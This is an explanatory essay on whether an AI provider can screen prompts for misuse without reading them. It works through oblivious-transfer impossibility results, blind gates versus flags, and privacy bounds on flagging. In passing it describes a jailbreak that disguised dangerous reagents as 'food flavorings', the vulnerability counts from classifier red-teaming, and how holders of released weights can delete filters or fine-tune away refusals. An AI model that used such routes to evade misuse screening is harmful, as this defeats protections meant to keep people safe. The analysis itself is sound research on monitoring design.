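# Can an AI provider screen prompts for misuse without being able to read them? What oblivious transfer and blind decryption show

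## What query privacy and misuse screening each require

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and generates text in reply. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep them on machines they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The company running the model, called the provider, therefore has a readable copy of every prompt, which it uses to look for people who want help with a weapon or a computer attack. Many customers would prefer that the provider had no such copy, because a hospital's prompts may contain patient records, for example, and a drug company's may reveal what it is working on.

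Query privacy means that the provider learns nothing about the content of a user's prompt. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have worked on protocols that let one party answer another's question without learning the question. Some of their results are directly relevant to whether a provider could offer query privacy and still screen for misuse.

### One prompt through an ordinary API

Encryption protects a prompt only on its way to the provider. For customers who want their traffic handled inside the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt it within that region. The provider then has the prompt in plain text, which an ordinary model needs to compute an answer. It also receives an account key and, if the customer follows OpenAI's advice, a stable code for the individual end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of a whole organisation.

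Providers screen for misuse with classifiers, programs that score a text for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable, its strongest line of models on general release, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including files and web search results, and can block an answer before it starts or partway through.

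*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design that requires little enough computation to run on all traffic. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Only exchanges with suspicious scores go on to a second check, which combines the probe with a separate classifier model. In a shadow run on real traffic, where the verdicts had no effect on users, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

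The same team found that checking prompts and answers separately misses some attacks. Attackers had got models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless if the answer is read without the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to a system that scores the answer together with its prompt, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Two is a small number from which to estimate a rate, but a lower rate makes sense. Good screening needs both the prompt and the answer, and the probe also needs the model's internal state.

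The consequences of a high score vary. OpenAI may hold back a response while a further check runs, and if the check fails, the user gets no text. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, the company returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google's *Additional usage policies* set a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store conversations by default, but it keeps those with its most capable models for 30 days and anything its safety systems have flagged for up to two years. It keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, a contract term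 under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request.

In most cases no employee reads a user's prompts. At Google, authorised staff may assess content that automated filters have flagged. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets a small set of approved reviewers open flagged conversations and records every access in a log the reviewers cannot alter, as it explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. These rules limit who may read prompts, but the provider is still able to read them, which query privacy in the strict sense would prevent.

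### A chemist, a secret model and a rule

Suppose a chemist at a drug company wants to send a prompt $x$ to a provider's model $M$ and get back the answer $M(x)$ without the provider learning which compound her employer is interested in. The provider keeps $M$ secret because the model is its product, and it has a rule $R$ that sorts prompts into allowed and forbidden.

Suppose the model accepts only four prompts, numbered 0 to 3. Prompts 0, 1 and 2 ask how to purify aspirin, caffeine and ibuprofen. Prompt 3 asks how to make a nerve agent, which the rule forbids. The permitted answers are the outputs the model would give to the prompts the rule allows, namely $M(0)$, $M(1)$ and $M(2)$.

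Real screening also looks at answers, and the "food flavorings" trick shows that it has to. If the prompt determines the answer, a rule about exchanges can still be written as a rule about prompts: it forbids $x$ whenever the pair $x$, $M(x)$ is bad. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, but the random numbers can be counted as part of $M$. Such a rule may be much harder to compute than to state.

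### Flags and blind gates

"Screening" can mean raising a flag, which is a signal to the provider that a prompt or account looks like misuse, or withholding the answer. People seldom distinguish the two because an ordinary API does both with the same classifier. A blind gate is a check that withholds the answer to a forbidden prompt without the provider learning either the prompt or the verdict.

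Suppose the chemist sends prompt 3. With a flag, the provider learns that her account requested something forbidden, and it can warn her, ban her or call the police. With a blind gate, she gets a blank response, but the provider sees the same thing as if she had asked about aspirin, so it has no reason to stop her from rewording the request and trying again.

Today's commercial misuse screens are not blind. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns a response marked as a refusal that names the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's own servers produce that response, so the company also learns the verdict. Flags can still limit what staff see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that gives the company's staff only the category and severity of a suspected violation, never the customer's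 text.

Even a narrow flag reveals something about the prompt, though, and strict query privacy requires that the provider learn nothing about it. In the four-prompt example, a provider that sees a flag knows the prompt was number 3, and if it sees no flag, it knows the prompt was one of the other three. With a real model and an enormous number of forbidden prompts, the provider learns far less from the flag, but still something. The definition of a blind gate doesn't create this conflict with query privacy, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

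### What it means to learn nothing

Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely using a party's view, which consists of everything the party sees during a protocol, including its own input, its random choices and the messages exchanged. The provider learns nothing about the prompt if its view has the same probability distribution whichever prompt the chemist chose. Even the cleverest analysis of that view then reveals nothing about the prompt.

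One also has to specify how badly the parties might behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to infer more from what it sees, as when a provider runs the model as promised and then searches its records. This is a weak opponent, so a protocol that protects the chemist only from an honest-but-curious provider may fail against one that sends her doctored messages. For the same reason, a proof that no protocol can protect her even from an honest-but-curious provider also rules out protection against providers that might behave worse.

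The connection also matters, because noise can be useful to a cryptographer. If a line randomly loses half of what is sent over it, the sender does not know which half arrived, and a protocol can use that uncertainty to provide privacy. A noiseless channel delivers every message exactly as sent, so both sides end up with identical records of what passed between them. The internet, with its error correction, is noiseless for practical purposes.

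Security comes in two strengths. Information-theoretic security, also called unconditional security, holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad. Take a four-bit message $m = 1010$ and a random four-bit key $k = 1100$, and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ:

$$c = m \oplus k = 1010 \oplus 1100 = 0110.$$

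An eavesdropper who intercepts 0110 can try all sixteen keys, but each key gives a different message (0111, for example, gives 0001). She ends up with all sixteen possible messages and no reason to prefer any of them. The chance of seeing 0110 was 1/16 whatever the message was, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of any message. For this to work, the two correspondents must already share a fresh random key as long as the message.

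Computational security holds only as long as some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. Ordinary public-key encryption has this kind of security. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key for decrypting. An opponent with unlimited time could use the published key to encrypt every possible message with every possible choice of random numbers until she produced the ciphertext she had intercepted. This attack works on any public-key scheme, so none of them has information-theoretic security. In practice, the attack takes far too much computation to carry out. That is enough protection for banks, but it can expire, since an opponent can store a ciphertext now and attack it later with a better algorithm.

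Neither kind of encryption, used in the ordinary way, lets the chemist get an answer while hiding her prompt from the provider. Both protect messages between two correspondents from a third party, but here the provider is one of the correspondents. An ordinary model can't make sense of the encrypted prompt without the decryption key, and giving the provider that key would let it read the prompt.

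### Oblivious transfer

Oblivious transfer is the protocol that would fit her situation. In the original version, introduced by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, a sender transmits a bit that arrives with probability one half, and the sender does not find out whether it did. The relevant version here is one-out-of-two oblivious transfer, in which the sender holds two messages, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The receiver picks $c$, either 0 or 1, and gets $x_c$. She learns nothing about the other message, and the sender learns nothing about $c$.

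Let the two messages be the answers about aspirin and caffeine. The chemist picks $c = 1$ and receives the caffeine answer. She learns nothing about the aspirin answer, and the provider does not learn which one she received. Meeting both requirements at once is difficult, though either is trivial alone. The provider could send both answers if only her choice had to stay hidden, and she could name the answer she wants if only the other one had to be protected.

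One-out-of-$n$ oblivious transfer is the same thing with $n$ messages and a choice $c$ between 0 and $n-1$. Hänggi and Winkler (2024), in *Insecurity of Quantum Two-Party Computation*, give three conditions that any such protocol must meet, each with room for a small error $\varepsilon$:

- The receiver ends up with the message she chose with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
- If the sender's messages are random, then whatever a cheating receiver does, what she holds at the end is within $\varepsilon$ of a situation in which all the messages but one are still completely random to her.
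- What the sender holds at the end differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between any two choices the receiver might have made.

The distance $D$ in the last two conditions determines how well someone can guess which of two equally likely situations produced what she sees. With the best possible test, she is right with probability $1/2 + D/2$. If $D = 2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a provider trying to tell an aspirin query from a caffeine query would be right at most 51% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing at random.

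A query to a secret model closely resembles this. Picture the model as a table with one row for every possible prompt. The chemist's prompt is a row number. She wants the answer in that row without revealing the row number, and the provider wants to reveal no other row. Cryptographers have studied this problem for databases as symmetric private information retrieval, which Hänggi and Winkler note is essentially one-out-of-$n$ oblivious transfer. Nobody could write out the table for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ prompts of just 100 tokens. That rules out the naive way of running the protocol, but it doesn't change the definition's requirements.

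Oblivious transfer doesn't fit this case perfectly, because its messages can be unrelated while a model's answers overlap. A good answer about purifying caffeine may reveal a fair amount about purifying something similar. The sensible requirement is that the chemist learn nothing beyond what her own prompt and answer imply. Cryptographers use the same standard for the general problem of computing a function on two parties' private inputs.

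The table can also accommodate half of screening. If the provider blanks out the forbidden rows before the transfer starts, a chemist who picks row 3 gets a blank and the provider never knows. A working oblivious transfer would therefore also provide a blind gate, without any loss of privacy. It could not provide a flag, because the sender in an oblivious transfer by definition learns nothing about the choice, and a flag would report a verdict on that choice to the provider.

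### The question

There are then three possible requirements: query privacy, screening (by a blind gate, a flag, or both), and secrecy of the answers the user did not ask for. Which combinations can a system meet at once, and under what assumptions?

Some combinations of these properties are easy to achieve. An ordinary API lets the provider screen prompts and keep secret the answers to questions users haven't asked, but it gives users no query privacy. Publishing the model for download gives users perfect query privacy, because they can run it on their own computers, but the provider can then no longer screen prompts or keep the other answers secret.

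A single provider that offered all three, using a blind gate for screening, would more or less be providing oblivious transfer. A well-known theorem rules out oblivious transfer with information-theoretic security over noiseless channels, so the provider has to rely on a further assumption, such as that a certain mathematical problem is hard, that two organisations do not pool what they see, or that a piece of hardware shuts out the company operating it.

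## Why one provider cannot have unconditional privacy and metered access together

The proof that unconditional oblivious transfer is impossible is short. It holds even when both parties follow the protocol exactly and the receiver's only misbehaviour is to keep the messages and analyse them afterwards.

### The proof

Let the provider hold two answers, $x_0$ about aspirin and $x_1$ about caffeine, and let $c$ be the chemist's choice. Each side also has private random bits, called its coins. The transcript $t$ is the list of all messages between them. Each message depends only on the sender's input (the two answers for the provider, $c$ for the chemist), the sender's coins and the messages so far. When the conversation ends, the chemist applies a fixed output rule to $c$, her coins and $t$.

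Assume that the output is always correct and that the provider's view has the same distribution for both values of $c$. The chemist asks about caffeine, so $c = 1$, and the conversation produces the transcript $t$.

1. Someone who wanted the aspirin answer could have produced the same transcript. If no coins could have led an aspirin query to $t$, the provider would know on seeing $t$ that she had asked about caffeine, and its view would depend on her choice after all.
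2. The chemist can find coins that fit. She goes through every possible sequence $r'$ and checks whether a person with choice 0 and coins $r'$, receiving the replies in $t$, would have sent exactly the messages she sent. She needs none of the provider's secrets for this, because $t$ contains all the replies.
3. Any $r'$ that passes the check would have led to $t$ in a real run with this provider. The provider would have received the same messages, so with the same answers and coins it would have sent the same replies.
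4. That run would have been an honest one with $c = 0$, and the protocol always gives the right answer. Applying the output rule to choice 0, coins $r'$ and transcript $t$ therefore gives $x_0$.

She already has $x_1$ in the ordinary way, so she holds both answers. The third step is a general property of two-party conversations. If two pairs of participants would produce the same transcript, they would still produce it if they swapped partners. *The All-or-Nothing Nature of Two-Party Secure Computation* (Beimel, Malkin and Micali, 1999) takes this property from earlier work by Benny Chor and Eyal Kushilevitz.

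A deliberately weak protocol makes the steps easy to follow. The chemist picks one random bit $r$ and sends $d = c \oplus r$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever her choice $c$ is. The provider sends back its answers in the order $(x_0, x_1)$ if $d = 0$ and $(x_1, x_0)$ if $d = 1$. She reads the first item if $r = 0$ and the second if $r = 1$, and is supposed to ignore the other one. Suppose $c = 1$ and $r = 1$. She sends $d = 0$, receives $(x_0, x_1)$ and reads the second item, $x_1$. She then works out that someone with choice 0 would have sent the same $d$ if their random bit were $r' = 0$, and that this person would read the first item, $x_0$.

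Nobody would use this protocol, because the user can read both answers. A better protocol makes the other answer hard to extract, but the search in the second step recovers it from any protocol. With 256 random bits there are about $10^{77}$ sequences to try, so the search is infeasible in practice, and the proof applies only to a user with unlimited computing power.

The attack needs only $t$, so an equally powerful eavesdropper could carry it out too. The chemist runs the whole attack on her own computer after the conversation ends, so the provider cannot detect it and has no reason to close her account.

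### What the proof assumes

The proof needs two parties, a noiseless channel between them, no secrets shared in advance, and unconditional protection for both sides. If the chemist divided her query between two organisations, neither would see the whole transcript, so the proof's first step would fail. If her computing power were limited, she could not finish the second step.

The third step would fail if the two parties shared secrets in advance. Suppose a trusted dealer gave the provider two random pads and gave the chemist one of them, without telling the provider which. With a suitable protocol, she can use her pad to unlock the answer she wants. To work out what the other choice would have given her, she has to guess the pad she never received. Every guess passes the check and gives a different answer, just as with the one-time pad.

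This works, but the pads have to be large. *On the Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Secure Function Evaluation* (Winkler and Wullschleger, 2012) shows that for perfect one-out-of-$n$ transfer of $k$-bit messages, the provider must start with at least $(n-1)k$ random bits that the receiver does not know, which is the combined length of the answers she is not supposed to get. Each transfer needs new bits, so with four prompts and 1,000-bit answers, the dealer would have to give the provider at least 3,000 such bits per query.

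Noise undermines the proof because the two sides no longer have identical records of the conversation. Claude Crépeau and Joe Kilian showed in the 1980s how to build oblivious transfer from a line that flips each bit with a known probability. The difficulty is that neither side can check how much noise the other one really suffers. Damgård, Kilian and Salvail (1998), in *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment*, studied a line that may flip a fraction $\delta$ of the bits but that a cheat, perhaps with a better antenna, can clean up to a fraction $\gamma$. They proved that such a line is useless for oblivious transfer once

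$$\delta \ge 2\gamma(1-\gamma).$$

If a cheater can reduce the noise to 10%, for example, a line that honest users experience as 18% noisy is already useless, because two people can imitate it over a noiseless line. The sender flips the bit with probability $\gamma$ before sending it, and the receiver flips it again with probability $\gamma$ on arrival. Each knows about one of the two flips and so faces noise of only $\gamma$, while someone who ignored that knowledge would see noise of $2\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which is 18% when $\gamma$ is 10%. The two could therefore do anything over the noiseless line that they could do over the noisy one, and the theorem applies to the noiseless line. An AI provider controls its own end of the connection, so a customer would have little reason to believe the provider's claim that its reception was poor.

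### Small errors and quantum channels

Cryptographers routinely accept a tiny chance of failure, and some tasks that no protocol can do perfectly become possible when small errors are allowed. The impossibility proof therefore matters only if it also covers protocols with small errors.

Winkler and Wullschleger measure the error $\varepsilon$ by comparing what a party actually sees with an imitation made up from that party's own input and output. If nobody can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$, the protocol has error $\varepsilon$. Winkler and Wullschleger reason that the sender does not learn which answer the receiver wants but must make sure that she can compute any of them, so the sender "cannot hold back any information" about its messages. For one-out-of-two transfer of single bits with nothing shared in advance, their bound reduces to

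$$7\varepsilon + 5h(\varepsilon) \ge 1, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

Any error below about 2.4% violates this inequality. The true minimum is probably a good deal higher, since the proof uses loose bounds at several points. Even a minimum of 2.4% is a serious problem, because designers normally expect to reduce an error to one in a billion by adding rounds or repeating the protocol. Neither method can get below the minimum here, because the longer protocol also runs over a noiseless channel and the same limit applies to it.

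Quantum communication looks more promising. In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually disturbs it, so reading the caffeine answer might destroy the aspirin answer. Two strangers can also use quantum messages to agree on a secret key with unconditional security, which they cannot do with ordinary messages.

Quantum protocols do not make oblivious transfer unconditionally secure. Hänggi and Winkler (2024) proved that any quantum protocol for it must have an error above 1/36, or about 2.8%. To learn more than one answer, the receiver follows the protocol but postpones all her measurements to the end, which the sender cannot notice. She then measures the answer she asked for, which barely disturbs her state because the result was nearly certain in advance. The sender's part of the joint quantum state is almost the same whichever answer she chooses, so by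 Uhlmann's theorem some operation on the receiver's part alone converts the state for one choice into nearly the state for another. Applying this operation is the quantum counterpart of searching for other coins. She then measures the next answer and repeats the process for the others.

Hänggi and Winkler (2025), in *Impossibility of Quantum Private Queries*, sharpened the estimate of how far she gets. If the protocol is correct and private for the user up to error $\varepsilon$, she can retrieve $m$ entries of a database with probability at least

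$$1 - 2m^2\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With an error of one in a million, she gets all four answers in the four-prompt example at least 96.8% of the time. This guaranteed probability falls as $m$ grows, and at that error the formula guarantees nothing beyond 22 answers. The formula therefore doesn't prove that an imperfect quantum protocol reveals all of a large database, but getting two answers is enough to violate the definition.

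The 2025 paper is mainly about the weaker goal of catching cheats instead of stopping them. Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone proposed a scheme for this, called quantum private queries, in 2008. This would suit an AI company, which can ban customers it catches cheating. But Hänggi and Winkler's attack defeats every scheme of this kind, because all the cheating happens after the protocol has ended.

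They also found that the database owner could cheat in the 2008 scheme. The owner loads each entry with a quantum superposition of all the valid answers and keeps a linked copy. When the user reads an entry, that entry settles on one answer while the other entries stay in superposition, and the owner can later measure which entry changed. With ten valid answers to each question, the owner could tell two candidate queries apart at least 95% of the time. Questions to a language model usually have many acceptable answers, so this weakness would be serious there.

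Similar limits apply to other functions. Osborn and Sikora (2022), in *A constant lower bound for any quantum protocol for secure function evaluation*, studied the general problem where one party learns a function of both parties' inputs. They found that the chances of successful cheating have a fixed minimum in any quantum protocol for such a task, so amplification cannot make one arbitrarily secure.

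### Trading one leak for the other

If some information has to leak, the parties can at least choose what leaks. Damgård, Kilian and Salvail analysed a weakened oblivious transfer in which a cheating sender learns the receiver's choice with probability $p$, and a cheating receiver learns both messages with probability $q$. They showed that the parties can combine many runs of this weak version into an oblivious transfer with negligible flaws if and only if $p + q < 1$.

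The second half follows from a simple protocol. With probability $q$, the provider sends both answers and the chemist keeps the one she wants. With probability $p = 1 - q$, she states her choice and the provider sends only that answer. This protocol needs only a noiseless line, so if the parties could build real oblivious transfer from it, they could build oblivious transfer from a noiseless line alone, which the theorem rules out.

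The first half means that no protocol can do better than this crude one. If another protocol achieved $p + q = 0.99$ over a noiseless line, the parties could amplify it into full oblivious transfer. The provider therefore loses a percentage point of secrecy for every percentage point of privacy the chemist gains.

Damgård and colleagues also considered protocols that sometimes give wrong answers. For instance, the parties can reduce both leaks to 40% if they exchange nothing useful in the remaining fifth of the runs and the chemist guesses the answer. If each answer is one bit, she would guess wrong in half of those runs, or 10% of all runs, which is too often for someone purifying a drug.

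The compromise is even worse for a provider that answers many queries with the same model, because sending everything even once permanently ends the model's secrecy. Suppose the provider accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending everything on each request. After a thousand requests, the probability that the model is still secret is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and the provider has read about 99.9% of the prompts.

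### From two messages to a model

These papers deal with bits, databases and abstract functions, so applying the proof to a language model takes a short derivation. As before, $M$ is the model and $x$ is the prompt.

Suppose a user who sends an allowed prompt $x$ always gets $M(x)$, a user who sends a forbidden one gets a refusal, and the provider's view has the same distribution for every prompt. Take the transcript $t$ of a single conversation and any other allowed prompt $x'$. Because the provider's view does not depend on the prompt, a user with prompt $x'$ could have reached $t$ with some choice of coins. A user with unlimited computing power can find such coins by search. As before, an honest run with $x'$ and those coins would have produced $t$, so the output rule gives her $M(x')$. She can repeat this for every allowed prompt.

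One transcript therefore contains every permitted answer. If the model chooses its words at random, the user gets one sampled answer per prompt, determined by the random numbers the provider used that time. The transcript also contains the answers to permitted follow-up questions, because a follow-up that includes the earlier exchange is a longer prompt.

Metered access means that the provider charges for each request or limits how many a customer can make. It fails against such a user because she can pay for one request, which stays under any rate limit, and then compute the other answers herself. The provider also loses the commercial benefit of keeping the model secret. The user may not know the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but she no longer needs the provider because she can reproduce that behaviour on everything the model is allowed to answer.

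All of this holds even when a user asks how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal. Her conversation has to look the same to the provider as one about caffeine, so it contains the caffeine answer and all the others.

### Which functions two parties can compute

Beimel, Malkin and Micali determined which private queries are possible between two parties with unlimited computing power, including queries less demanding than oblivious transfer. They considered any finite function $f$ that takes one input from each party and gives the result to only one of them. The parties can compute $f$ securely if and only if it contains no "insecure minor". An insecure minor consists of two possible inputs for each party such that, when the party who learns the result uses one of its inputs, both of the other party's inputs give the same result, and when it uses its other input, they give different results.

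For an AI provider, the columns are models it might have and the rows are prompts a user might send. Suppose two candidate models, $M$ and $M'$, recommend different ways of purifying caffeine:

| | Provider has $M$ | Provider has $M'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 3 (nerve agent) | refusal | refusal |
| Prompt 1 (caffeine) | "recrystallise it" | "sublime it" |

This is an insecure minor. To see why it is fatal, write $T(M, x)$ for the distribution of transcripts when the provider has $M$ and the user sends $x$. Then

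$$T(M,1) = T(M,3) = T(M',3) = T(M',1).$$

The two outer equalities hold because the provider must not be able to tell a caffeine query from a nerve-agent query. The middle one holds because a user who gets only a refusal must not find out which model the provider has. So a conversation about caffeine looks the same with either model. But the chemist has to extract "recrystallise it" from one conversation and "sublime it" from the other, which she can't do if the two are indistinguishable. Beimel and colleagues complete the argument by using the exchange property from the earlier proof to show that the conversations remain indistinguishable even to someone who knows the chemist's coins.

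Any screened model contains such a minor unless the user already knows all its permitted answers. A forbidden prompt gives one row, of identical refusals, and an allowed prompt on which two possible models disagree gives the other. An unscreened model also contains one if two possible models give the same answer to one prompt and different answers to another, as realistic models would.

In a function without an insecure minor, a single result determines all the others. The provider could publish its answer to one fixed prompt, and users could work out the answers to every other prompt from it. Beimel and colleagues proved that if one plain message of this sort cannot give unconditional security, a longer exchange cannot either, even between honest-but-curious parties.

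Hänggi and Winkler draw the boundary slightly differently. They call a function trivial if a single input would reveal its outputs for all the others, since a cheating receiver could always choose that input and the sender might as well send everything. A language model would be trivial in this sense only if one permitted prompt made it disclose its answers to all the rest. An answer of a few pages is too short to do that unless the provider's model is one of very few possibilities.

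### Sending a table of permitted answers

That argument relies on a forbidden prompt, but it does not prove that private screening is impossible. The middle equality expresses the requirement that a refused user learn nothing about the permitted answers. A provider can drop that requirement and still screen prompts.

In the four-prompt example, it could send every customer this:

| Prompt | Entry |
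|---|---|
| 0 (aspirin) | $M(0)$ |
| 1 (caffeine) | $M(1)$ |
| 2 (ibuprofen) | $M(2)$ |
| 3 (nerve agent) | refusal |

The chemist looks up her row at home. She sends no message that depends on her prompt, so the provider sees the same thing for all four prompts, and she has perfect query privacy. The gate works too, because $M(3)$ is not in the table. Even with unlimited computing power, she can't recover it except to the extent that the other three answers imply it. The provider also doesn't learn whether anyone looked at row 3, so this is a blind gate against an opponent with any amount of computing power.

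The theorem therefore rules out keeping the remaining permitted answers secret, but it does not rule out screening. This is a problem for a provider that wants to sell answers one at a time or stop competitors from copying its model. A public body that wanted only to keep dangerous answers out of circulation could in principle send the whole table of permitted answers and still achieve its aim.

However, it would be a weaker gate than the one on an ordinary API. The provider has to apply its rule to every prompt in advance and cannot withdraw an answer once someone finds a dangerous one. A user can also see from the table exactly where the refusals begin, and can look for gaps as long as she likes without the provider counting her attempts or receiving a flag. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found a low rate of serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's newer system, but a low rate protects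 much better when the provider can notice somebody making thousands of attempts.

The more obvious objection is that the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and $10^{5000}$ of 1,000 tokens (only a page or two of text). The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody will ever store such a table, let alone run a model on every row to fill it in.

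### How much the provider has to send

*Private Information Retrieval*, by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, showed that complete privacy with a single database requires the user to download all of it, so a shorter message would not do the same job. This is true even though private information retrieval drops the symmetric version's requirement that the user learn no other entries, which leaves the amount of communication as the only difficulty.

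The earlier proof explains why. Suppose the database has $n$ bits, the user's choice is perfectly hidden, and she always gets the right bit. A reader with unlimited computing power can then recover every bit from the transcript, so two different databases cannot produce the same transcript. There are $2^n$ possible databases, so there must be at least $2^n$ possible transcripts, and at least one of them must be $n$ bits or longer. Sending the whole database also takes $n$ bits, so no protocol that meets these conditions can use less communication in the worst case.

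Quantum messages can reduce the communication a single-server protocol needs, but the known saving keeps queries private only if the server follows the protocol exactly. *Privacy in Quantum Communication Complexity* (2014) describes such a protocol, which uses about $\sqrt{n}$ quantum bits for a database of $n$ bits, or roughly a million for a trillion-bit database. If the server can put its input into a superposition, communication must again grow in proportion to $n$. Baumeler and Broadbent (2013), in *Quantum Private Information Retrieval has linear communication complexity*, proved a linear bound of this kind that holds even when privacy and correctness are only approximate.

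These bounds are less discouraging for a language model. Counting transcripts gives $n$ bits because a database can contain any of $2^n$ patterns. A model's answers are far from arbitrary, since a comparatively small set of weights generates them all. There are at most $2^{1.6 \text{ trillion}}$ models with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, so the same counting argument gives a bound of at most 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. The provider can meet that bound by sending the weights, which is a large but practical download.

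Released weights are in this sense a compact version of the table. They give the user the same query privacy, and the provider loses metered access and secrecy just as it does with the table. But the provider can leave a row of the table blank, whereas the weights generate an answer to any prompt, including prompt 3.

The provider could package a classifier with the weights, but the user controls the computer and can delete the classifier. The provider could train the model to refuse, but a user with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The provider could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release. That may be worthwhile, but it produces a different model, which may lack some of the chemistry that the chemist needs.

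In theory, a compact gate exists. It is the smallest circuit, meaning a fixed network of simple logical operations, that reproduces the table with its refusals, with ties broken alphabetically. It is no larger than a circuit that runs the model and the screening rule together, so it is about as compact as the weights plus a filter. The table alone determines which circuit this is, so even a user with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it that she could not learn from the table. The circuit has no separate filter that she could delete to reveal forbidden answers.

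A provider would have to compare candidates on $10^{5000}$ prompts to find that circuit by brute force. In practice, it can release only the weights it has, and it cannot enforce a gate on them.

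## How much a provider must learn in order to flag misuse

A provider can withhold forbidden answers by offering only a table of permitted ones, but it never learns who tried to get the forbidden ones. To warn or ban those users, it needs a flag, and flags conflict with query privacy for a much simpler reason than the one behind the oblivious transfer theorem.

### A flag computed from a view that hides the prompt

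Under query privacy, the provider's view has the same distribution for every prompt. Any flag it computes from that view, perhaps with some random choices of its own, then has the same distribution too, so

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{prompt } 3) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{prompt } 1).$$

If the provider flags 90% of requests for a nerve agent, it also flags 90% of requests about caffeine. It would do equally well by flagging 90% of all prompts at random.

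This argument holds even if the channel is noisy and the user has limited computing power. It also holds if several organisations run the system together, as long as the flag reaches the provider.

The usual definition of secrecy conflicts with flagging misuse. *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy, 2012) counts a message as secret if seeing the ciphertext doesn't help anyone guess any function of the message. One such function is the message's first bit, which might record a vote. Another is whether a prompt is forbidden, which a provider must learn in order to flag it.

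A provider can still act on evidence unrelated to the prompt, such as a stolen credit card. If people with stolen cards send more harmful prompts than others, flagging their accounts will catch more misuse than flagging accounts at random. But within any one account, a harmless prompt is as likely to be flagged as a harmful one.

### What a small leak allows

Suppose the view does leak a little. Toss a coin to decide whether the provider receives a harmful prompt or a harmless one, and let it guess which. Boche, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels*, describe security as a game of this kind, in which an eavesdropper should do no better than chance at telling two messages apart. Before the provider sees anything, its uncertainty about the coin is exactly one bit. Let $I$ be the average number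 of bits by which its view reduces that uncertainty. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the provider flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones. Then

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot I}.$$

The proof uses the distance $D$ between the provider's views of harmful and harmless prompts. The left side is at most $D$ because no test can separate two distributions by more than the distance between them. Each distribution lies $D/2$ from their average. Pinsker's inequality says that a distance of $D/2$ requires at least $2(D/2)^2 = D^2/2$ nats of information (units based on the natural logarithm). Converting to bits gives $I \ln 2 \ge D^2/2$, and rearranging gives the bound. Bellare and colleagues prove a slightly looser version without the factor $\ln 2$.

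A leak of 0.01 bits therefore allows a gap of at most about 12 percentage points between how often a flag fires on harmful prompts and how often it fires on harmless ones. A flag that fires on 56% of harmful prompts and 44% of harmless ones is very close to this limit, and it is too inaccurate to use. If the provider allowed no false positives, 0.01 bits would let it catch only about 2% of harmful prompts. A flag that catches 90% of harmful prompts and fires on 0.1% of harmless ones carries about 0.75 bits in this game, out of a possible 1.

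An average can hide a large leak that happens rarely. Differential privacy is a stricter measure that limits every possible outcome. Computer scientists developed it for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record, and here the prompt takes the place of the record. The provider's view is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two prompts $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible views,

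$$P(\text{view in } S \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{view in } S \mid x').$$

Take $S$ to be the views that set off the flag, $x$ a harmful prompt and $x'$ a harmless one. The true-positive rate is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, which is a theorem that Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved for statistical tests in general. With false positives held at 0.1%, the limits are as follows:

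| $\varepsilon$ | Most misuse a flag can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect query privacy) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6.8 | 90% |

*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) starts instead from the error rates and calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ that permits them, which is the larger of $\ln(\text{TPR}/\text{FPR})$ and $\ln((1-\text{FPR})/(1-\text{TPR}))$. For a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, these are 6.8 and 2.3, so the provider needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.8. This gives very little privacy in the ordinary sense, because some views would be 900 times as likely with a harmful prompt as with a harmless one.

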